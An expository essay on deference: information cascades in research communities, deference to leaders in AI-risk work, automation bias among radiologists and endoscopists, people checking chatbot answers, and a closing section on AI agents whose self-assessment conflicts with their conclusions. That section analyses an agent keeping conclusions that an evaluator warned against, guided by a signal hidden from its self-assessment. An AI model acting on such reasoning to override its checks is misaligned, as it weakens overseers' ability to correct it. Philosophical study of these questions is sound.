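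If Maya and Noor had chosen differently, their evidence would have cancelled out and Omar would have started afresh. Copying therefore begins as soon as one approach leads by two. For each new pair of researchers there are three possibilities:

- both have correct evidence, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the group settles on the better approach;
- both have misleading evidence, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the group settles on the worse one;
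- their evidence differs, with probability 4/9, and the next pair starts again.

The group therefore ends up with the worse approach with probability (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

This figure doesn't improve as the group grows. The chance that copying hasn't begun after ten choices is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%, and on average the group uses the evidence of only 3.6 people. If 101 researchers showed one another their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

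Each researcher in the model has a good reason to join the crowd, because one who always goes by their own evidence is wrong one time in three, and copying improves on that. If Omar's evidence points to B, he has a 67% chance of being right if he copies and a 33% chance if he doesn't. Following his own evidence would make him more likely to be wrong, but everyone after him would learn something from his choice, so later researchers would get most of the benefit.

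Suppose the researchers agreed to keep following their own evidence until one approach had a larger lead. If they start copying at a lead of k, the chance of settling on the worse approach is 1/(2ᵏ + 1).

| Lead at which people start copying | Chance that the group settles on the worse approach | Average number of people who use their own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.6 |
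| 3 | 11% | 7 |
| 5 | 3% | 14.1 |

A leading thinker can make a group less accurate even if she is better informed than everyone else. Suppose Maya's evidence is right 70% of the time, and everyone else's is still right 67% of the time. If Maya chooses A, Noor should now copy her even if Noor's own evidence favors B, because that evidence only reduces the odds for A from 7:3 to 7:6. Everyone else should copy Maya too, so the group is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% when everyone's evidence was equally reliable. If Maya speaks first, she has to be right more than 80% of the time for the group to benefit from her advantage.

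If Maya speaks second instead, the group is wrong about 22% of the time, because it also learns what the first speaker's evidence was. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a precedent from the Talmud, which says that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

Researchers don't usually choose in a fixed order, and they publish arguments as well as conclusions. A reader who can assess an argument learns more from it than from the conclusion alone. But a newcomer who sees only which problems most people work on is in much the same position as Omar.

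### Drawing balls from an urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model on people. They used two urns, one with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other with two marked "b" and one marked "a". The experimenters chose an urn at random without saying which. Participants took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from it and then publicly guessing the urn, so each knew all the earlier guesses. A ball pointed to the right urn two times in three, as in the example of the researchers. Participants earned money if their own guess was right.

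In 56 rounds, the early draws were lopsided enough for a cascade to be possible. One formed in 41 of those rounds, or 73%.

This doesn't show that the participants reasoned as the model assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found little sign that people combined the evidence by Bayes's theorem. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. If people lean towards their own evidence, real groups may do better than the model predicts, because copying starts later. But people in an urn experiment have no reason to think that the first person to guess is unusually wise, whereas newcomers to a research community often think this about its leaders.

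Rewards also affect whether people share their own evidence. Hung and Plott, in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added groups whose members earned money when the majority was right, and others whose members earned it by conforming. Only the first of these rewards gives people a reason to announce their own draw even when copying is the safer guess. Researchers who need grants and jobs from people who share the prevailing view may be closer to the group paid to conform.

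### What breaks a cascade

A cascade that has lasted through a thousand choices still rests on a lead of two pieces of evidence. One new public finding can therefore end it, even if that finding is no stronger than the evidence each person already holds. If the finding favours B, the odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose own evidence also favours B then faces even odds and chooses B. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore call such cascades fragile. The people in them may not realise how fragile they are, because a thousand people agreeing looks like much more evidence than it is.

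A better-informed latecomer can also break a cascade. If their evidence is right more than 80% of the time and points to B, they should choose B despite the crowd. Others will learn from this choice if they know how good the latecomer's evidence is, but otherwise they may take it for a mistake.

Mild overconfidence also makes a community less likely to settle on the wrong answer. The one-in-five figure applies if people follow their own evidence when the overall evidence is balanced. If they toss a coin instead, the formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues' review gives a 2/7 chance, or 29%, of settling on the wrong answer. People who slightly overrate their own evidence never see the overall evidence as balanced, so they never toss the coin and the chance falls back to 20%. Lewis similarly suspects that people may have to be overconfident to do the best science, though he sees this as a drawback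 for the community to limit.

Cascades also become less likely when people can give finer answers, such as probabilities instead of a choice between A and B. Suppose Maya gives A a 67% chance, Noor hears her and says 80%, and Omar hears both and says 67%. The drop from 80% shows that Omar's evidence pointed to B, although A is still his first choice. Listeners can work this out only if they know whom each speaker had already heard, which they usually don't in a community where people talk privately and read the same posts.

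### Reporting one's own estimate separately

Lewis shows how this leads to double counting. Beatrice takes his advice and announces 60% instead of her own estimate of 40%, while Adam goes on saying 80%. Charlie, another peer, thinks 40%. Their own estimates average about 53%, but a listener who averages the announced figures gets 60%, because Beatrice's figure already gives Adam's estimate half the weight.

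As a remedy, Lewis proposes giving two figures, one's credence "by my lights" and "all things considered". These are the independent estimate and the final belief that Grace wanted to score separately. Beatrice can say that she would put the chance at 40% on her own but believes it is 60% after hearing Adam. Lewis thinks the first figure is usually more useful to publish, because other people can combine it with their own estimates.

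In the cascade, Omar could say, "My evidence points to B, but I'm choosing A." He would still make the choice most likely to be right, and later researchers would learn what his evidence was. If everyone did this, the group could combine all its evidence, and its error rate would fall towards zero as the group grew. Full deference prevents this because Omar would have no estimate of his own to report.

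But Omar still needs some evidence. If gathering it took him a month, he might reasonably not bother, since it wouldn't change his choice. Lewis accepts that modest people could become free riders, and that nobody would discover anything if everyone did this. He quotes Sumner, who tries to reach conclusions about economics independently of the consensus and calls this his "worker ant" role. But Sumner says that if he became dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy instead of his own. Perhaps few people can spend a career on a view they expect to be wrong.

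It can also be hard to say what one would have thought alone. In *broad timelines*, a discussion of when transformative AI will arrive, one contributor gives probabilities close to their non-deferring view to avoid "deference cascades", but says this view is difficult to separate from their deferring one because it came from talking to many people.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 forum users said whom they deferred to most on the subject. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on it. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the counts may not represent the wider forum communities. An answer of "myself" also doesn't show that a view is independent, since someone can read Cotra's report, absorb its assumptions and forget where they came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're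 deferring to* suggests saying plainly, for example, that one defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that one has no view and doesn't know whom to trust.

### Deferring openly

Lewis, who wants more deference to outside experts, complained that effective altruists already deferred too much to a small set of "thought leaders" within the movement. An AI-risk researcher who writes as TsviBT has made a similar complaint about his own field. TsviBT (2022), in *Dangers of deference*, accepts that deferring often makes sense but lists several ways in which it goes wrong:

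- People who copy a conclusion lack the reasoning behind it, so they can't use it well or revise it when new evidence arrives.
- They find it discouraging to act on a plan when they can't see why it is good.
- They have less reason to look for information, because they expect to defer anyway, so the group takes in less that is new.
- They repeat one person's evidence until it looks like many people's.
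- Their beliefs and actions become correlated, and worthwhile possibilities go unexplored.
- They guess at a leader's beliefs from the leader's behaviour and adopt the guess. They may also adopt a position that the leader takes only for public relations.
- Money that follows borrowed opinions attracts hype, fraud and people seeking power.

TsviBT adds that all this gets worse when people choose whom to follow by looking at who already has followers. A leader's following then grows partly because it is large, as in a cascade.

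In November 2025 he gave an example from his own career. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would explain how it might help with controlling advanced AI. He now wishes he had said that he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He could still have given the longer explanation afterwards. He thinks the field followed Yudkowsky into doing too much technical research and too little to persuade the world not to build dangerous AI. This is a judgement, since nobody can rerun those years with different priorities. But if many researchers had given the short answer, critics would at least have known whose reasoning to examine.

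*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), which TsviBT posted the same month, suggests ways to defer better. The first is to name the source. If ten people say a drug causes brain bleeding and all cite the same study, a listener knows to count that evidence once, and anyone who knows the study is flawed can say so. Someone who can't defend a borrowed view in a debate can send critics to the person it came from. TsviBT thinks leaders should answer such critics or change their minds, and asks less of their followers.

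TsviBT also recommends saying what would end the deference. He couldn't assess a technical argument about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory. But he would trust an expert less if someone showed him that the expert had made visible errors, had often put forward plausible arguments that later proved wrong, or had fake credentials. Goldman offers a novice similar checks. If you name such failings in advance, you are less likely to explain them away.

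Finally, he would give leaders "stewardship, not authority". A steward looks after something that belongs to someone else, who can take it back. TsviBT holds that people who defer remain responsible for their judgements, and should keep a record, ideally a public one, of how well the steward has handled those judgements. They can check a leader's forecasts against the outcomes, though these may be years away. But a choice between research programmes may never have a clear outcome, which would leave people with little except arguments and their own estimates to judge it by.

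### Whether newcomers could have avoided deferring

One reader objected that people needn't have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy. They could have taken his writings into account, looked for considerations he had missed, and formed their own view. The reader said that several of Yudkowsky's strategic choices had seemed mistaken even at the time, and that people planning to spend their careers on AI risk could have become expert in these questions first. The reader also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a direction, and that people had trusted him too much on direction.

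TsviBT replied that he had been arguing against such deference himself, and had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. But he thought some deference was unavoidable, because each of the questions was hard enough to take up a career, and someone just starting out couldn't master all of them. People can choose only which questions to investigate for themselves, and in what order.

The reader is right that weighing a leader's arguments is different from adopting the leader's conclusions, and that it takes much less time than a career. TsviBT is right that nobody can do even this thoroughly for every question that matters. A community can address this by dividing the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 researchers split evenly across 20 yes/no questions, with 25 people investigating each. If each researcher is right two times in three and works independently, the majority is wrong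 about 4% of the time, compared with 20% in the cascade.

All 500 researchers can then adopt the majority's answer on all 20 questions, including the one they studied themselves. Each question still gets 25 separate estimates, even though each researcher defers on almost all the questions. But if those 25 researchers all learned the subject from the same leading thinker, their majority may be little more reliable than any one of them.

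## Doctors who read scans with diagnostic software

Radiologists learn to read scans for themselves, so they have their own estimates, unlike many newcomers who defer to a leading thinker. They can compare the software's answer with their own reading, look at the image again, and sometimes learn from a biopsy which was right. These are good conditions for catching an expert's errors, but working beside software that is nearly always right changes where people look and how much they trust what they see.

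Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and give too little attention to evidence against them. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software didn't mark. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which people accept the system's incorrect output, as when a radiologist calls a harmless shadow suspicious because the software marked it.

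Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers, not pilots, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). A related study, *Automation*, found that people made omission errors because they had the aid, not out of general complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on events where it made no error, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it is wrong.

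In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on breast X-rays. The radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, then rated each image themselves on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten of the supposed AI ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
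|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column follows from the other two. The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%, so only the most experienced group did as well as someone who copied every suggestion would have. The radiologists accepted many of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

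Every image came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, Sánchez (2026) adds that software in clinical use is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that the study's readings had no consequences for patients.

### Colonoscopies with the software switched off

The radiologists in that experiment made their errors when they were shown a wrong suggestion. Relying on software might also weaken the skill doctors need to catch its errors. If so, they would read scans less accurately with the software turned off.

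During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced diagnostic software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors kept doing many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. All 19 doctors were experienced,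 with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

With the software on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That rate was higher than their 22.4% with it off, but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any software. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefits, if doctors in the unaided groups were already relying on it at other times.

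The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose 74%, from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 after. Doctors with that much more work may hurry or tire, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted. The detection rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after).

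In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the work as "hypothesis-generating".

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

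| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds after removal runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, which excludes a lasting loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland.

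The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian study also counted polyps of 5 mm or more, a measure that wouldn't show a similar loss if the Polish doctors mostly overlooked very small adenomas, as the steady number of advanced ones would suggest. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came well over a year after their first, on average, so ordinary learning could also have hidden some loss. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates held steady after the software arrived, but learning could have hidden a loss there too.

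### Cancers that the software didn't mark

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib and colleagues, studied omission errors among ten experienced readers from Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes, and read the same images again six weeks later with AI marks on them. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

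The AI had also put false marks on 14 images of women without cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers correctly cleared 39% of these images with the AI's help and 21% without it. A false mark draws the reader's attention to a spot, and an experienced reader who looks there may see that nothing is wrong. When the software misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to check, and if the reader also passes the image as clean, no disagreement prompts a second look.

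Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which 12 radiologists each read 150 mammograms. With AI, they looked at the lesions for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and at the rest of the breast for less time. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

Less experienced readers have more trouble with false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in arteries, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they read without the AI, but only 23% when they read with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern fits Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience reduced commission errors.

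### Why patients can still gain

A simple inequality shows how software can cause such errors and still be worth using. Suppose that it is wrong on a share e of cases. When it is right, it raises the doctor's accuracy by g, and when it is wrong, it lowers the doctor's accuracy by l. It helps on balance if

(1 − e) × g > e × l.

In the NHS experiment, l was 32 percentage points for cancers that the AI missed. The test set was designed to include many of these, 14 out of 40 cancers, so e was 35%. At that rate, the AI would have to raise detection of the other cancers by more than 17 points to make up for the loss. If it missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough.

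The largest randomised trial found a net gain in detection. Sánchez summarises the results of this Swedish trial, MASAI, which included about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent most of them to a single radiologist, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and they had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

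Finding more cancers doesn't rule out omission errors, because radiologists might find many extra small tumours and still miss others that the AI didn't mark. MASAI therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. These provide independent feedback, since a woman can find a lump without knowing how anyone read her mammogram. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, so any extra omission errors can't have had a large net effect. Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer.

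### People who check a chatbot's answers

Doctors gain more from software that marks images than from chatbots, and Sánchez suggests this may be because marks are easier to check. A doctor can look at the marked spot, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. In one randomised trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

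Sánchez also describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult a language model on six cases, and for half the doctors the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its answers. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

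In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people who had to judge a model's answers in subjects they didn't know. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants made a guess, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and gave a final answer.

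Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Their overall score implies that they also answered wrongly on about 103 of the 576 questions it got right. So when they departed from its original answer, they were right only about 41% of the time, less than the 50% needed to make overriding it worthwhile.

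In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed that its replies contradicted each other, worked out the answer from those replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

The second study gave people much more time and access to outside sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 paid freelancers recorded their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This also happened in the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became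 more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it.

The websites could have provided independent feedback, but participants searched them already knowing which answer to expect, much as the liver group judged its chromosome counts by the textbook figure. The participants' final accuracy was about 74%. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, scored 73%. If their errors had been independent of the model's, someone with that accuracy would have disagreed with it on about 9 of its 12 wrong answers and about 10 of its 36 right ones. Those 19 or so answers would have been worth checking more closely. But the ten people's scores varied widely, with two higher than those of all 106 people who saw the model's answers and two lower than almost all of the 106.

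### How well the remedies work

Researchers have tested some remedies directly. For others, the evidence comes from studies with a different purpose.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without seeing the software's verdict | ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study | Two radiologists plus AI as a separate third reader did better than two radiologists alone |
| Recording a guess before consulting a model | Both studies by Recchia and colleagues | Final accuracy no higher than the model's |
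| Seeing the model's arguments for both answers | Recchia and colleagues, first study | 73% accuracy, compared with 69% without the arguments; not a significant difference overall, but better when the model was wrong |
| A list of points to research | Recchia and colleagues, second study | 73% accuracy, compared with 74% without the list |
| A course on using AI | The trial with 44 doctors | Wrong advice still misled trained doctors; no untrained group for comparison |
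| Regular work without the software | Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided detection fell anyway |

Having radiologists read a scan before they see the AI's verdict has the best support, although ScreenTrustCAD, as described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, didn't compare radiologists who did this with radiologists who saw the verdict. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had seen a problem, so each reading could catch errors in the others. British screening services already have two people read each mammogram, but *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* finds that they agree more often when the first reader is the more experienced, so their readings aren't fully independent.

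Recording a first answer did little for Recchia's participants, probably because their initial guesses were right only 55% of the time. That is barely better than a coin toss, so when the model disagreed with a guess, participants had little reason to suspect the model was wrong. The ten people who did their research alone had estimates worth comparing with the model's, and so does an experienced radiologist.

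*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explaining the software's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. Arguments for both answers may have worked better because they gave people a reason to doubt the model as well as to believe it, but the people who saw them had worse Brier scores. Intensive-care specialists and others at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) recommend showing doctors how uncertain the software is, but they don't report how much this helps.

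Researchers, including Dratsch and colleagues, have so far used planted errors mainly to measure how often readers miss the software's mistakes. A hospital could do the same by mixing old images with known wrong marks into a day's work. If a reader caught 30 of 50 such errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 46% and 74%. None of these experiments tested whether people who regularly see planted errors get better at catching real ones.

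Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend scheduled periods of work without AI. The Polish doctors already had these. After the software was introduced, they did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies counted (47%) without it. If relying on the software did weaken their detection, that much unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. But the unaided colonoscopies did reveal the fall in detection, whereas a hospital that never switches its software off can't tell how well its doctors would manage without it.

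### When the software does better alone

A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, but better than the people alone when the people were more accurate. The doctors using GPT-4 and the participants in Recchia's first study also did worse than the model alone.

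*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 NHS mammograms. Working alone, the system found more cancers than the human but raised slightly more false alarms. It identified 54.1% of the cancers, and the human identified 43.7%. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, and the human cleared 95.2%.

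Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when people can overrule this system. Using the records of 45,602 women, they replaced the second human reader with the AI. When a case needed arbitration, usually because the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of human readers decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

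The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, which came to light before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening. The AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of all interval cancers in the study before arbitration, but only 9% remained flagged afterward.

This doesn't mean the arbitrators should have deferred to the AI every time. Based on the percentages that Warren and colleagues report, arbitration cleared about 3,860 women without cancer and about 117 with it, a ratio of 33 to 1. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who found no cancer in the marked place was right about that place.

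If a hospital lets software decide alone, it loses the arbitrators and has to find the software's errors some other way. Individual doctors can't do this well. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Recurring errors are one reason Lange gives for not deferring, but a doctor who sees one alert at a time can't calculate these rates.

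Monitoring across many patients can reveal some faults. When NHS staff tried Google's system at 12 sites, they found that the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold for flagging women. A change in the share of women flagged can show up within weeks, but it doesn't reveal which results are wrong.

People could also read a random sample of the mammograms that the software had cleared, without knowing its result. But at MASAI's rate of interval cancers, 1,000 cleared mammograms would include only one or two from women whose cancer later came to light, and a reader might not see anything on those either. Counting interval cancers across a whole programme is more informative. At the same rate, there would be about 78 among 50,000 women screened, give or take 9. If a fault in the software raised the number to 100, the people running the programme could probably tell that something was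 wrong. In Britain, the full count would take three years, which is the time between mammograms.

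## AI agents that judge their own conclusions

A hospital can check its diagnostic software against radiologists who haven't seen the software's results. An AI agent that reviews its own work produces both the conclusion and the judgement of it, so its designers have to decide what happens when the two conflict. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that the obvious policy, dropping any conclusion the agent judges to be unjustified, can make the agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

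### A sound conclusion and a mistaken warning

In Agolli's example, an AI agent examines the source code of a software library, which is ready-made code that many programs use. It traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and correctly infers that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. Before the agent files its report, a separate evaluator with an excellent record reviews the investigation. The evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a particular mistake. This time the warning is wrong, but the agent can't know that.

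The source code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether the function is dangerous. The warning is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether the agent's reasoning was sound. An accountant who finishes a sum at 1 a.m. and learns that people make twice as many slips after midnight also has higher-order evidence about the sum, but has learned nothing about the figures themselves.

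Agolli uses "self-assessment" for the part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified. In the example, the self-assessment accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the function is dangerous. The agent is then epistemically akratic, meaning that it believes something while judging that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. A designer could prevent this with what Agolli calls a "veto", a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

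A language model may not believe anything. If it prints a conclusion and later prints that its analysis doesn't support that conclusion, it may only be responding to two different prompts. Agolli would call the conclusion a belief only if the agent kept reasoning from it and acting on it. But his advice to designers doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is a belief, since two processes in one system can conflict even if neither is one.

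### Which attitude should give way

Many philosophers hold that a rational person is never akratic. That alone doesn't settle what the agent should do, because it could end the conflict by giving up either the conclusion or the judgement against it. Agolli distinguishes three answers:

- On **defeat views**, the warning removes the justification that the source code provided, so the agent should drop the conclusion even though the warning is misleading. Otherwise it could dismiss any warning by arguing that the function is dangerous, so its reasoning must have been right and the warning wrong. Philosophers call this circular move "bootstrapping".
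- On the **right-reason view**, which Michael Titelbaum defends, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. The source code does support the conclusion, so the agent should drop the judgement that it doesn't.
- On **level-splitting views**, neither has to go. The source code justifies the conclusion and the warning justifies the judgement, although the judgement happens to be false.

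An agent that can't tell a misleading warning from an accurate one gets little practical help from this debate. The best argument for always deferring starts from that difficulty. Agolli takes the argument from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a leading level-splitter, who evaluates ways of responding to warnings by how well they do over many cases. If most warnings are right, an agent that drops every conclusion it is warned about will drop more mistaken conclusions than correct ones. Dropping only the mistaken ones would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people normally can't do this because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice, just as climbers can't arrange to double-check their equipment only on the days when they have made a mistake with it.

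Raz's track-record argument for always following an authority has much the same structure, and it fails when people can identify the questions on which they do better than the authority. Agolli thinks some AI agents could do something similar. In an AI agent, an internal signal might influence which conclusions the agent keeps without being available to the process that judges them. Agolli calls such an agent "dissociated". It would be an exception to the usual assumption that a mind sensitive to its own errors can use that sensitivity when it assesses itself.

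### A thousand warned cases

Agolli illustrates the consequences with invented numbers. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and receives a warning about each. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 conclusions come from defective reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores minus 1, and dropping either scores 0. The internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones.

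| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore every warning | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

The agent should always defer if it lacks the signal, but with the signal it does better by keeping 140 of the conclusions, even though each came with a warning from an evaluator that is right 90% of the time. Unsound conclusions outnumber sound ones nine to one, so the signal helps only if it is more than nine times as likely to appear in a sound case as in an unsound one, and here it is 19 times as likely.

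The agent's self-assessment can't see this signal, but Agolli gives it some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the inference. The 1,000 cases then divide as follows:

| Evidence present | Sound | Unsound | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and favourable check | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
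| Favourable check only | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Neither | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

When the check is favourable, 40 of 60 conclusions are sound, so the self-assessment approves them. When it isn't, only 60 of 940 are sound, so the self-assessment rejects them. It is therefore right about 40 + 880 = 920 of the 1,000 cases. (This is less impressive than it sounds, because rejecting everything would be right 900 times.)

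A veto matters only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, where a veto would remove 57 sound conclusions and 44 unsound ones, lowering the score from 50 to 37. Most of the self-assessment's correct rejections are among the 839 cases in the last row, where the agent drops the conclusion anyway. The self-assessment is right in only 44% of its disagreements with the agent, compared with 89% for the expert in the earlier example of 1,000 questions.

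Agolli also proves a general result: if the self-assessment's information doesn't screen off the signal, relying on the self-assessment alone can discard a conclusion worth keeping, for some weightings of the two kinds of mistake. It doesn't screen off the signal in this example, because among conclusions with no favourable check, 6% are sound overall, but 56% of those with the signal are.

The self-assessment is still useful in the 101 disputed cases. Suppose the agent has to report the conclusions it keeps. A report scores 1 if its reasoning was sound and minus 1 if it wasn't. Before reporting, the agent can give up 0.2 points to run a check that reveals whether the reasoning was sound, and withhold the report if it wasn't.

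- For the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves, reporting at once scores 38 − 1 = 37, and checking first scores 38 − 39 × 0.2 = 30.2.
- For the 101 that it rejects, reporting at once scores 57 − 44 = 13, and checking first scores 57 − 101 × 0.2 = 36.8.

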